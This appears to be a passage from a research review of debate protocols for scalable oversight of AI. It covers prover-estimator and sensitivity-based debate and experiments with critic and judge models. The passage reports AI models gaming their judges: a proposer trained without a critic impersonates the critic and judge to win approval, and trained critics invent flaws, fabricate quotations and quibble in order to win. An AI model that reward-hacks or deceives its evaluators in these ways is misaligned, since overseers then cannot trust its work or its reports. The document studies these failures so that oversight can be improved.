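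Barnes and Christiano saw one exception, an argument whose conclusion still holds despite a few mistakes. The conclusion can be false only if the argument contains many mistakes, and then a random search will soon find one. Two later protocols build on this idea.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the critic doesn't have to name the bad claim. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, says how probable it is that the right answer is "yes". Each round then goes as follows:

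1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into a few sub-claims. An agreed rule determines the answer to the claim from the answers to the sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another. Together with the rule, these imply a new probability for the claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the difference, on average. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
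5. Alice chooses a sub-claim for the next round, which starts from Bob's probability for it.

In the last round, a human judge's verdict replaces Bob's new probability. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches one drawn at random according to Bob's first probability.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten sub-claims that must all be true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob knows that the conclusion is false and has given it a probability of 0. He now says that exactly one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. This gives each sub-claim a probability of 90% and still gives the conclusion 0, so he hasn't contradicted himself. (If he had treated the ten as independent, his figures would have implied 35% for the conclusion, and Alice could have profited from the difference.)

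Suppose Alice picks a sub-claim, says that 90% is too low, and the judge rules on the sub-claim immediately. Nine times out of ten it is true, and she gains 0.1. One time out of ten it is false, and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, and she would also gain nothing by saying "too high". To gain on average, she would have to know more than Bob about where the flaw is.

If instead the conclusion is true and Alice can answer every sub-claim, she can respond to a probability of 0 from Bob by saying that it is too low. If he then gives accurate probabilities for the sub-claims, they contradict his 0 and Alice gains. If he gives inaccurate ones, she picks the sub-claim he is most wrong about, and he faces the same choice in each round until the judge gives a verdict.

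Bob can still try to spread his error across the sub-claims. When all ten are true, he can again say that exactly one is false. His figures are consistent with a probability of 0 that all ten are true, but he is wrong by only 10 percentage points on each. After three such rounds, he is wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, so he loses very little from the judge's verdict.

The stability condition limits how thinly Bob can spread his error across sub-claims. A decomposition is ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If ten sub-claims must all be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. The protocol fixes ρ in advance and multiplies the stakes by it in every round. As long as Alice's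 decompositions are ρ-stable, the higher stakes make up for Bob's smaller errors.

The guarantee has two parts. First, if Alice has stable decompositions, can answer all the sub-claims, and is honest, her expected payoff over d rounds is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, including one that relies on flaws nobody can find, Bob has a reply that limits her average payoff to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. An Alice who is right on 80% of questions therefore earns at most about 80% of what an honest Alice could earn.

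Bob's reply needs more computation than Alice's strategy, by a factor that includes 8^q, where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. Since 8^q is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, Alice can use only a few at a time.

The theorem shows that Bob has a good reply but doesn't provide a practical way to find it. The proof constructs the reply by repeatedly adjusting Bob's probabilities wherever Alice could distinguish them from the true answers, but this procedure requires knowing those answers. Developers would have to rely on training to produce a similar estimator.

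Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried such training with language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy showed no lasting improvement, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator put each near 50%. Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. Their evidence doesn't establish that, since models this small may be unable to break down a claim or judge the parts. They acknowledge that the results don't refute the theory and that they did not test obfuscated arguments.

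The original theorem also contained a mistake. The paper first defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main proof fail. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given above.

### Testing whether an argument is too fragile

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and commits to an answer for each. She loses if these answers don't lead, by the agreed rule, to the one she is defending. She also loses immediately if Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the sub-claims. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues with that one. At the bottom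 level, a human judge checks the remaining sub-claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it is right.

Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. She names 66 that she says do. If most of the 99 do not, then at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding a false claim, or slightly more than a quarter. If he checks ten at random, he has at least a 96% chance of finding one.

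Now suppose she says only 50 of the 99 papers meet the description. A single mistake would overturn the majority. If she is wrong about one paper, Bob has a 1 in 50 chance of picking it, and checking ten raises that to only 20%. To be sure of finding it, he would have to check all 50. Under the new protocol, he can instead object that the argument is too sensitive.

Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims for which reversing all of Alice's answers would change the conclusion. Each sub-claim is given a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is ρ.

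When Alice says that 66 papers support her, reversing the majority requires changing at least 17 of those answers. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. (As the number of papers grows, the value for a two-thirds majority approaches 4.) When she says that 50 papers support her, each is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because reversing them gives the true answers and therefore the right conclusion. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, out of a total of ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a sub-claim she answered wrongly. He only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, and doesn't need to know anything about the papers.

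The corrected paper on prover-estimator debate shows that its stability condition amounts to the same limit on ρ. Both protocols therefore cover the same kinds of argument, but the new guarantee is stronger because it applies to every individual question instead of to an average over many. Bob can also use the same way of picking against all of Alice's strategies. This should make training easier, although Li and colleagues give only a theoretical analysis.

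### The cost of three levels

If Alice's original answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of continuing with another wrong answer. After d levels, his chance of catching her is at least 1/ρᵈ, or ρ⁻ᵈ. The table shows what this means for three levels of 99 sub-claims each, if the argument has the same structure at every level:

| What Alice claims at each level | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a wrong answer in one debate |
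|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the sub-claims are true, and a majority is enough | about 4 | 1 in 64 |
| 50 of the 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all are needed | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

The full tree has 99³, or 970,299, sub-claims at the bottom, whereas 4³ is only 64. Bob may have only a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer in a single debate, but he can repeat it. After 64 attempts his chance is at least 63%, and after about 300 it is 99%. Each attempt requires at most one human judgment, so he needs about 300 judgments instead of nearly a million.

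Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. A checker with an error rate of at most δ, whatever the human verdicts turn out to be, needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ verdicts. If ρ is at least 4 at each of the three levels, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 52 verdicts. If all 99 sub-claims are needed at every level, it needs more than 776,000.

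The proof starts from a case in which Alice's answer is right. A checker that asks for only a few verdicts leaves most of the tree unexamined. When ρ is high, there is always a set of bottom-level verdicts that would change the conclusion if reversed but that the checker is unlikely to ask about. The checker will usually give the same answer whether or not they are reversed, so it must often be wrong in one of the two cases. This is true even if it can see Alice's whole tree and has an honest Bob to help.

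The bound assumes that the bottom-level questions are all different and that nobody has any other information about the verdicts. If Bob could tell which sub-claims were false, he could go straight to one of them, as he does in bisection. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could avoid the bound by using Bob's own ability to solve problems. A protocol might also use knowledge of how people reach their verdicts, but Li and colleagues doubt that the known methods for doing this with computer programs would work for people.

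### True conclusions that rest on fragile arguments

A limit on ρ can also make an honest debater lose. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support Alice's assumption, everything she has said is true, including her conclusion. But if the limit is 4, she still loses unless she can find a more robust argument. Prover-estimator debate has the same drawback, because Bob can spread his doubts so thinly over the sub-claims that she gains too little by correcting them.

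Proofs and long calculations are the clearest cases, because every step has to be right. The new protocol helps little with them, as the example of the 1,024 payments in the previous section shows. In each of ten rounds, Alice splits the calculation into halves, both of which must be right, so ρ is 2. Bob's guaranteed chance of catching a mistake is therefore 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, the same as if he had picked one step at random.

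An argument that a chain is broken is much less sensitive. If Alice says that a conclusion fails because sub-claim 37 is false, her argument depends only on that answer, so ρ is 1. Certifying one failure takes less work than certifying that nothing fails, as with countermodels and proofs in propositional logic. But in an obfuscated argument nobody can name the false sub-claim, so nobody can provide the easier certificate.

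The designers of both protocols argue that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many uncertain human judgments all being right. This is sensible when the judgments really are uncertain. If each of 99 judgments is 99% reliable and their errors are independent, the chance that all are correct is only 37%. An honest Alice may also have several arguments to choose from, and she needs only one that is robust enough. To argue that a drug works, she could trace every step of how it acts in the body or point out that two thirds of the trials found it effective.

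A program such as Lean can check mathematical steps without relying on a person's judgment. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and using debate for the rest. Lean can check an argument even if it has a million steps that all have to be right, provided someone can state them formally.

That leaves long chains of expert reasoning that nobody can formalize, such as the honest physics arguments. An expert may be justified in trusting every link, but a lay judge can't easily confirm that all of them hold. When *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the first version of its protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but said that it didn't solve the original examples. Barnes had always seen the problem as telling good long arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting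 every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then also reject good ones.

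## What experiments show about judges and critics in debate

A debate helps a weak judge only if the critic finds real flaws and describes them in a way the judge can check. The theorems in the last two sections give conditions under which a critic could do this, but we need experiments to learn whether language models actually do.

Early experiments only partly settled whether critics and debate help judges. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that model-written critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries, though the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, had models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Judges did better with two debaters than with one "consultant" arguing for a single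 answer. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that this advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story. Some of it probably came from debaters quoting evidence rather than exposing bad arguments. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, code and logic, and found smaller gains.

These comparisons also handicapped the consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues removed both complications by letting the judge see the whole problem and the consultant defend its own answer.

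### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. The same model, acting as the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and the two then argued. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also ruled on solutions after hearing only the proposer.

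The table gives the share of correct verdicts. The critic's column shows how often its own "agree" or "disagree" was right.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Judge, hearing only the proposer | Critic | Judge, hearing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 80.8% | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 69.7% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 80.5% | 89.4% | 87.9% |
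| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 81.9% | 79.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 76.4% | 76.4% | 77.6% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash accepted about half of the wrong solutions when it was given only the proposer's argument, and 22% when it was also given the critic's. The small differences in the last two pairings could easily be due to chance.

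In those two pairings the critic was no more accurate than the judge, so always copying the critic's verdict would not have made the judge more accurate. In the first three, the judge's final accuracy was within three points of the critic's, so copying would have worked about as well as judging. The accuracy figures therefore can't show that the judges checked anything.

To find out whether judges did their own checking, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and classify how judges reached their correct verdicts. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the debates that ended in a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts when there was only a proposer, but in 31% when there was also a critic, whose objection it tended to summarize instead of testing. No person checked these classifications,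 though labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

The researchers conclude that a critic helps if it is more accurate than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two conditions because it had only five pairings, two of which met neither condition. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they revised in June 2026, describes the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

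The critic also helps less when the judge does better alone. It raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score by 14 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The gain fell to 7 points when the researchers removed instructions telling the judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own tests. It was 3 points with the original instructions and a judge as large as the critic. In both cases, the judge's score without a critic rose, while its score with a critic hardly changed.

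In the successful pairings, the debate after the critic's opening statement rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only that statement agreed with judges who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a single independent critique is valuable, but it doesn't test whether debaters can narrow a long dispute over many rounds.

### A claim the judge could test

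One of the programming problems asks for a tree, in which every point except the root hangs from another point. The size of a point's subtree is the number of points below it, plus one for the point itself. Given n and s, the program must build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that none exists.

Three points can form only two shapes. If two points hang directly from the root, the sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which total 5. If the points form a chain, the sizes are 3, 2 and 1, which total 6. Totals of 3 and 4 are impossible, but the proposer's program rejected a request as too small only if s was less than n.

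Without a critic, the judge traced the problem's sample inputs and one easy case, then approved the program. In the debate, the critic said the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which is 5 for three points. The judge worked this out for itself, then tried n = 3 and s = 3, a case neither debater had run. The program built a tree with a total of 5, so the judge rejected the program.

The input n = 3, s = 3 is a flaw witness that anyone can confirm by drawing the two trees. The critic hadn't supplied this input, but its claim was specific enough for the judge to find it. In one of the ARC puzzles, the judge followed up an objection that the critic had raised and then abandoned. The proposer's grid contained two copies of the input, while every example had exactly one.

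A judge can also reject a correct witness. In a debate between the gpt-oss models, the proposer's program set m to 1, doubled it for as long as it was less than n, and printed 4m. The critic objected that the program fails when n is 0, where the right answer is 1. The program does fail there, although it prints 4, not 0 as the critic said. The judge drew up a table of test cases in which it gave the program a special rule for n = 0 that the program doesn't have, and it dismissed the objection with 99% confidence.

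### Invented flaws

Critics also made up flaws in correct solutions. One traced a correct program by hand, skipped the line that lowers a counter after each pass, and reported that the program printed −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the skipped line, but the critic repeated the same trace. Another critic worked out the right rule for an ARC puzzle and the right contents of row 9, then claimed that the proposer's row had a 7 where it actually had a 6. The proposer quoted the row, but the critic didn't withdraw the claim.

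Both objections have the form of a flaw witness, with a specific line or square and a specific wrong value. A judge can see that the second is false by looking up the square. To refute the first, the judge has to trace the program correctly, which the critic failed to do.

Judges invented flaws too. In one debate, both sides agreed that a program was correct, and it passed all ten hidden tests. The judge rejected it, claiming that one instruction would overwrite the last item in a list when an index was −1. But the line just above prevents that instruction from running in that case. The judge had been told to construct its own counterexample, which may have encouraged it to invent one.

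Most critics missed flaws much more often than they invented them. A judge could trust some critics' objections much more than others'. About 3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's objections were to correct solutions, compared with 15% for Qwen3.5-122B and a third for Qwen3.5-35B.

### Did the critic find the flaw or just win?

In these figures, an objection counts as invented only if the solution was correct, so they leave out cases where a critic rejects a wrong solution for a made-up reason, as proof graders sometimes do.

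To detect such cases, researchers need flawed solutions in which the errors are already known. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled collections of these in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, with experts' notes on what is wrong. With this information, a critic's win can mean three different things:

- If the solution is correct, the critic persuaded the judge of something false.
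- If the solution is flawed and the objection matches the experts' notes, the critic found the flaw.
- If the solution is flawed but the objection doesn't match, the critic probably won with a false reason. It may also have found an error that the experts missed.

Recchia and colleagues tested whether models that detect a flawed solution can also identify the error, though they ran no debates. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The best model identified the first error in only 69% of the flawed solutions.

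Their hardest test resembles a judge's task when a critic bluffs about a wrong solution. Models read arguments that reached the right verdict on a Python program but did not correctly identify its errors. The best model found what was wrong with the argument in 40% of cases, and human experts did so in 26%. The experts often disagreed with each other, and a language model decided whether two explanations matched, so some answers counted as failures may have described the right flaw in different words. But both people and models tended to overlook errors in arguments whose conclusions they accepted.

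This matters most if developers train the critic, because rewarding it for winning does not discourage bluffing. DeepSeekMath-V2's second check was meant to solve the same problem.

### Training both sides against a fixed judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model practises on problems and is rewarded according to the verdicts of another model, the judge. It may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problems, a behaviour called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents this on competition-style mathematics.

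In one experiment, a model called Alice writes a solution and a model called Bob argues that it is wrong. Alice and Bob are the same model, roughly as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different instructions. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that is not trained during the experiment. It votes eight times, and each side's score is its share of the votes, so if Alice gets six votes, she scores 0.75 and Bob scores 0.25. The comparison runs leave Bob out. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

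The judge must decide whether Alice's final answer is correct. It is instructed to ignore persuasive language and to examine Bob's critique closely, because he is supposed to look for flaws even in correct solutions. Alice may use standard facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proof. If she relies on an advanced theorem, a paper or a published competition solution without proving the result in full, the judge must mark her incorrect. The judge decides what counts as advanced, and is also warned that Alice may cite results that don't exist.

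This rule is a simple defence against fabricated citations, which the judge couldn't look up because it has no search tool. But it also requires the judge to reject a correct answer that relies on a real theorem. An unsupported citation is a gap in the argument, and the rule places the burden of proof on Alice.

With Bob, accuracy on problems set aside for testing peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain comes from only a few training runs, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty. More importantly, accuracy without Bob fell after its peak while the judge's approval kept rising, whereas accuracy with him stayed near its peak for much longer. Developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so a method whose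 accuracy holds up longer is valuable to them.

One of Alice's solutions from late in training without Bob shows what went wrong. A boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile, in that order, at various times during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch if letter 8 has already been typed. Alice answered 128 because she assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. Her count leaves out orders such as 5, 9, 2, which is possible if letters 2 and 5 are left at lunch, since the secretary might type 5 before letter 9 arrives. Her solution also contained imagined remarks by Bob and the judge approving her reasoning, and the judge accepted it. By 30% of the way through training without Bob, about 90% of Alice's solutions impersonated Bob or the judge.

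Bob could find real flaws. In one problem, Alice's answer required three positive numbers with a product of 1 and a sum of about 3.62, which she took to be the smallest sum the problem allowed. Bob objected that the numbers her answer required do not exist. The judge confirmed this by showing that all three numbers would have to be equal at her claimed minimum, which would make each number 1 and the sum 3, not 3.62.

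### What critics learn when they are rewarded for winning

In most runs, Bob had instructions to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded. He learned to point out skipped steps and to quibble about wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem were real or complex. The reward mattered more than the instructions, since a version of Bob with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way.

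The judge could resist some of Bob's deception. When Bob made up an objection to a correct solution about logarithms, the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed it. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob easily swayed this judge by inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the question. Letting Alice reply helped the weakened judge but not the standard one. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals rarely matter when the judge can check the first objection.

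In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every time, even with the standard judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics trained in debate will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

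A further test suggests that Bob's main difficulty wasn't telling whether a solution was correct. He learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers used correct answers to reward him for doing so, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for Bob to learn from or too unlikely to change its verdict.

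It is unclear whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, a 2026 study by Arcadia Alignment, found that improving only the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. That study selected the best of many sampled answers instead of training the models, which may explain the difference.

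### Tests of recursive debate

The theoretical guarantees rely on debaters breaking a claim into parts and repeating the process on one of them. Only one of these experiments has debaters do this, and it was Guan and Hou's unsuccessful attempt to train small models for prover-estimator debate. Their estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly below zero. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version for four days but completed only 120 rounds.

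They also describe a comparison protocol in which a challenger picks one sub-claim to attack, much as Bob does in bisection, but report no results for it. Their experiment therefore can't show whether asking for probabilities was the problem.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average, which suggests that narrowing a dispute helps judges even when the models aren't competing.

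### Questions with no known answer

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only where they have the correct answers, so the main results come from code, puzzles and mathematics. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to use debate only after checking that the critic is more accurate than the judge on the kind of question they care about. That check also requires correct answers. Without them, a developer could see that the critic often changes the judge's mind, but not whether the judge becomes more accurate.

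Debate can appear to mislead judges when the answer key is wrong. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced the high acceptance rate to errors in the tasks and tests. One task asked for the dates in a range, including both endpoints, but its test required nine dates for 1 to 10 January instead of ten. When the judge accepted solutions that returned ten, this counted as a mistake. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks.

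A correct final answer is also weak evidence that the argument for it is sound. In a trial debate about an inequality by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer assumed without proof which sequence of numbers gives the maximum. The critic accepted this assumption, and the final number was right. A benchmark that checks only the number would count the debate as a success.

Kenton and colleagues' judge faces the opposite difficulty. Even if Bob exposes a bad step, Alice's final answer may still be correct, like the pupil's 1/4, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself, which debate was supposed to spare it. A judge asked whether Alice's derivation is correct could stop at the bad step, but experts would have to mark whole proofs to provide a reward based on that question.

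When a question is about research plans or values, there may be no calculation that settles an objection, as there was with the two trees. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on these questions. Arcadia Alignment worry that on such questions models will become convincing faster than they become accurate.

It is also unclear how far results with AI judges apply to people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared the two on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, with 507 human participants. The study accounted for judges' prior beliefs to avoid crediting debate with answers they already knew. It found that debate led people, but not the weaker models, to correct their judgments. Experiments with weak AI judges may therefore underestimate how much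 debate would help people, at least on questions like these, where the researchers know which answer is right.
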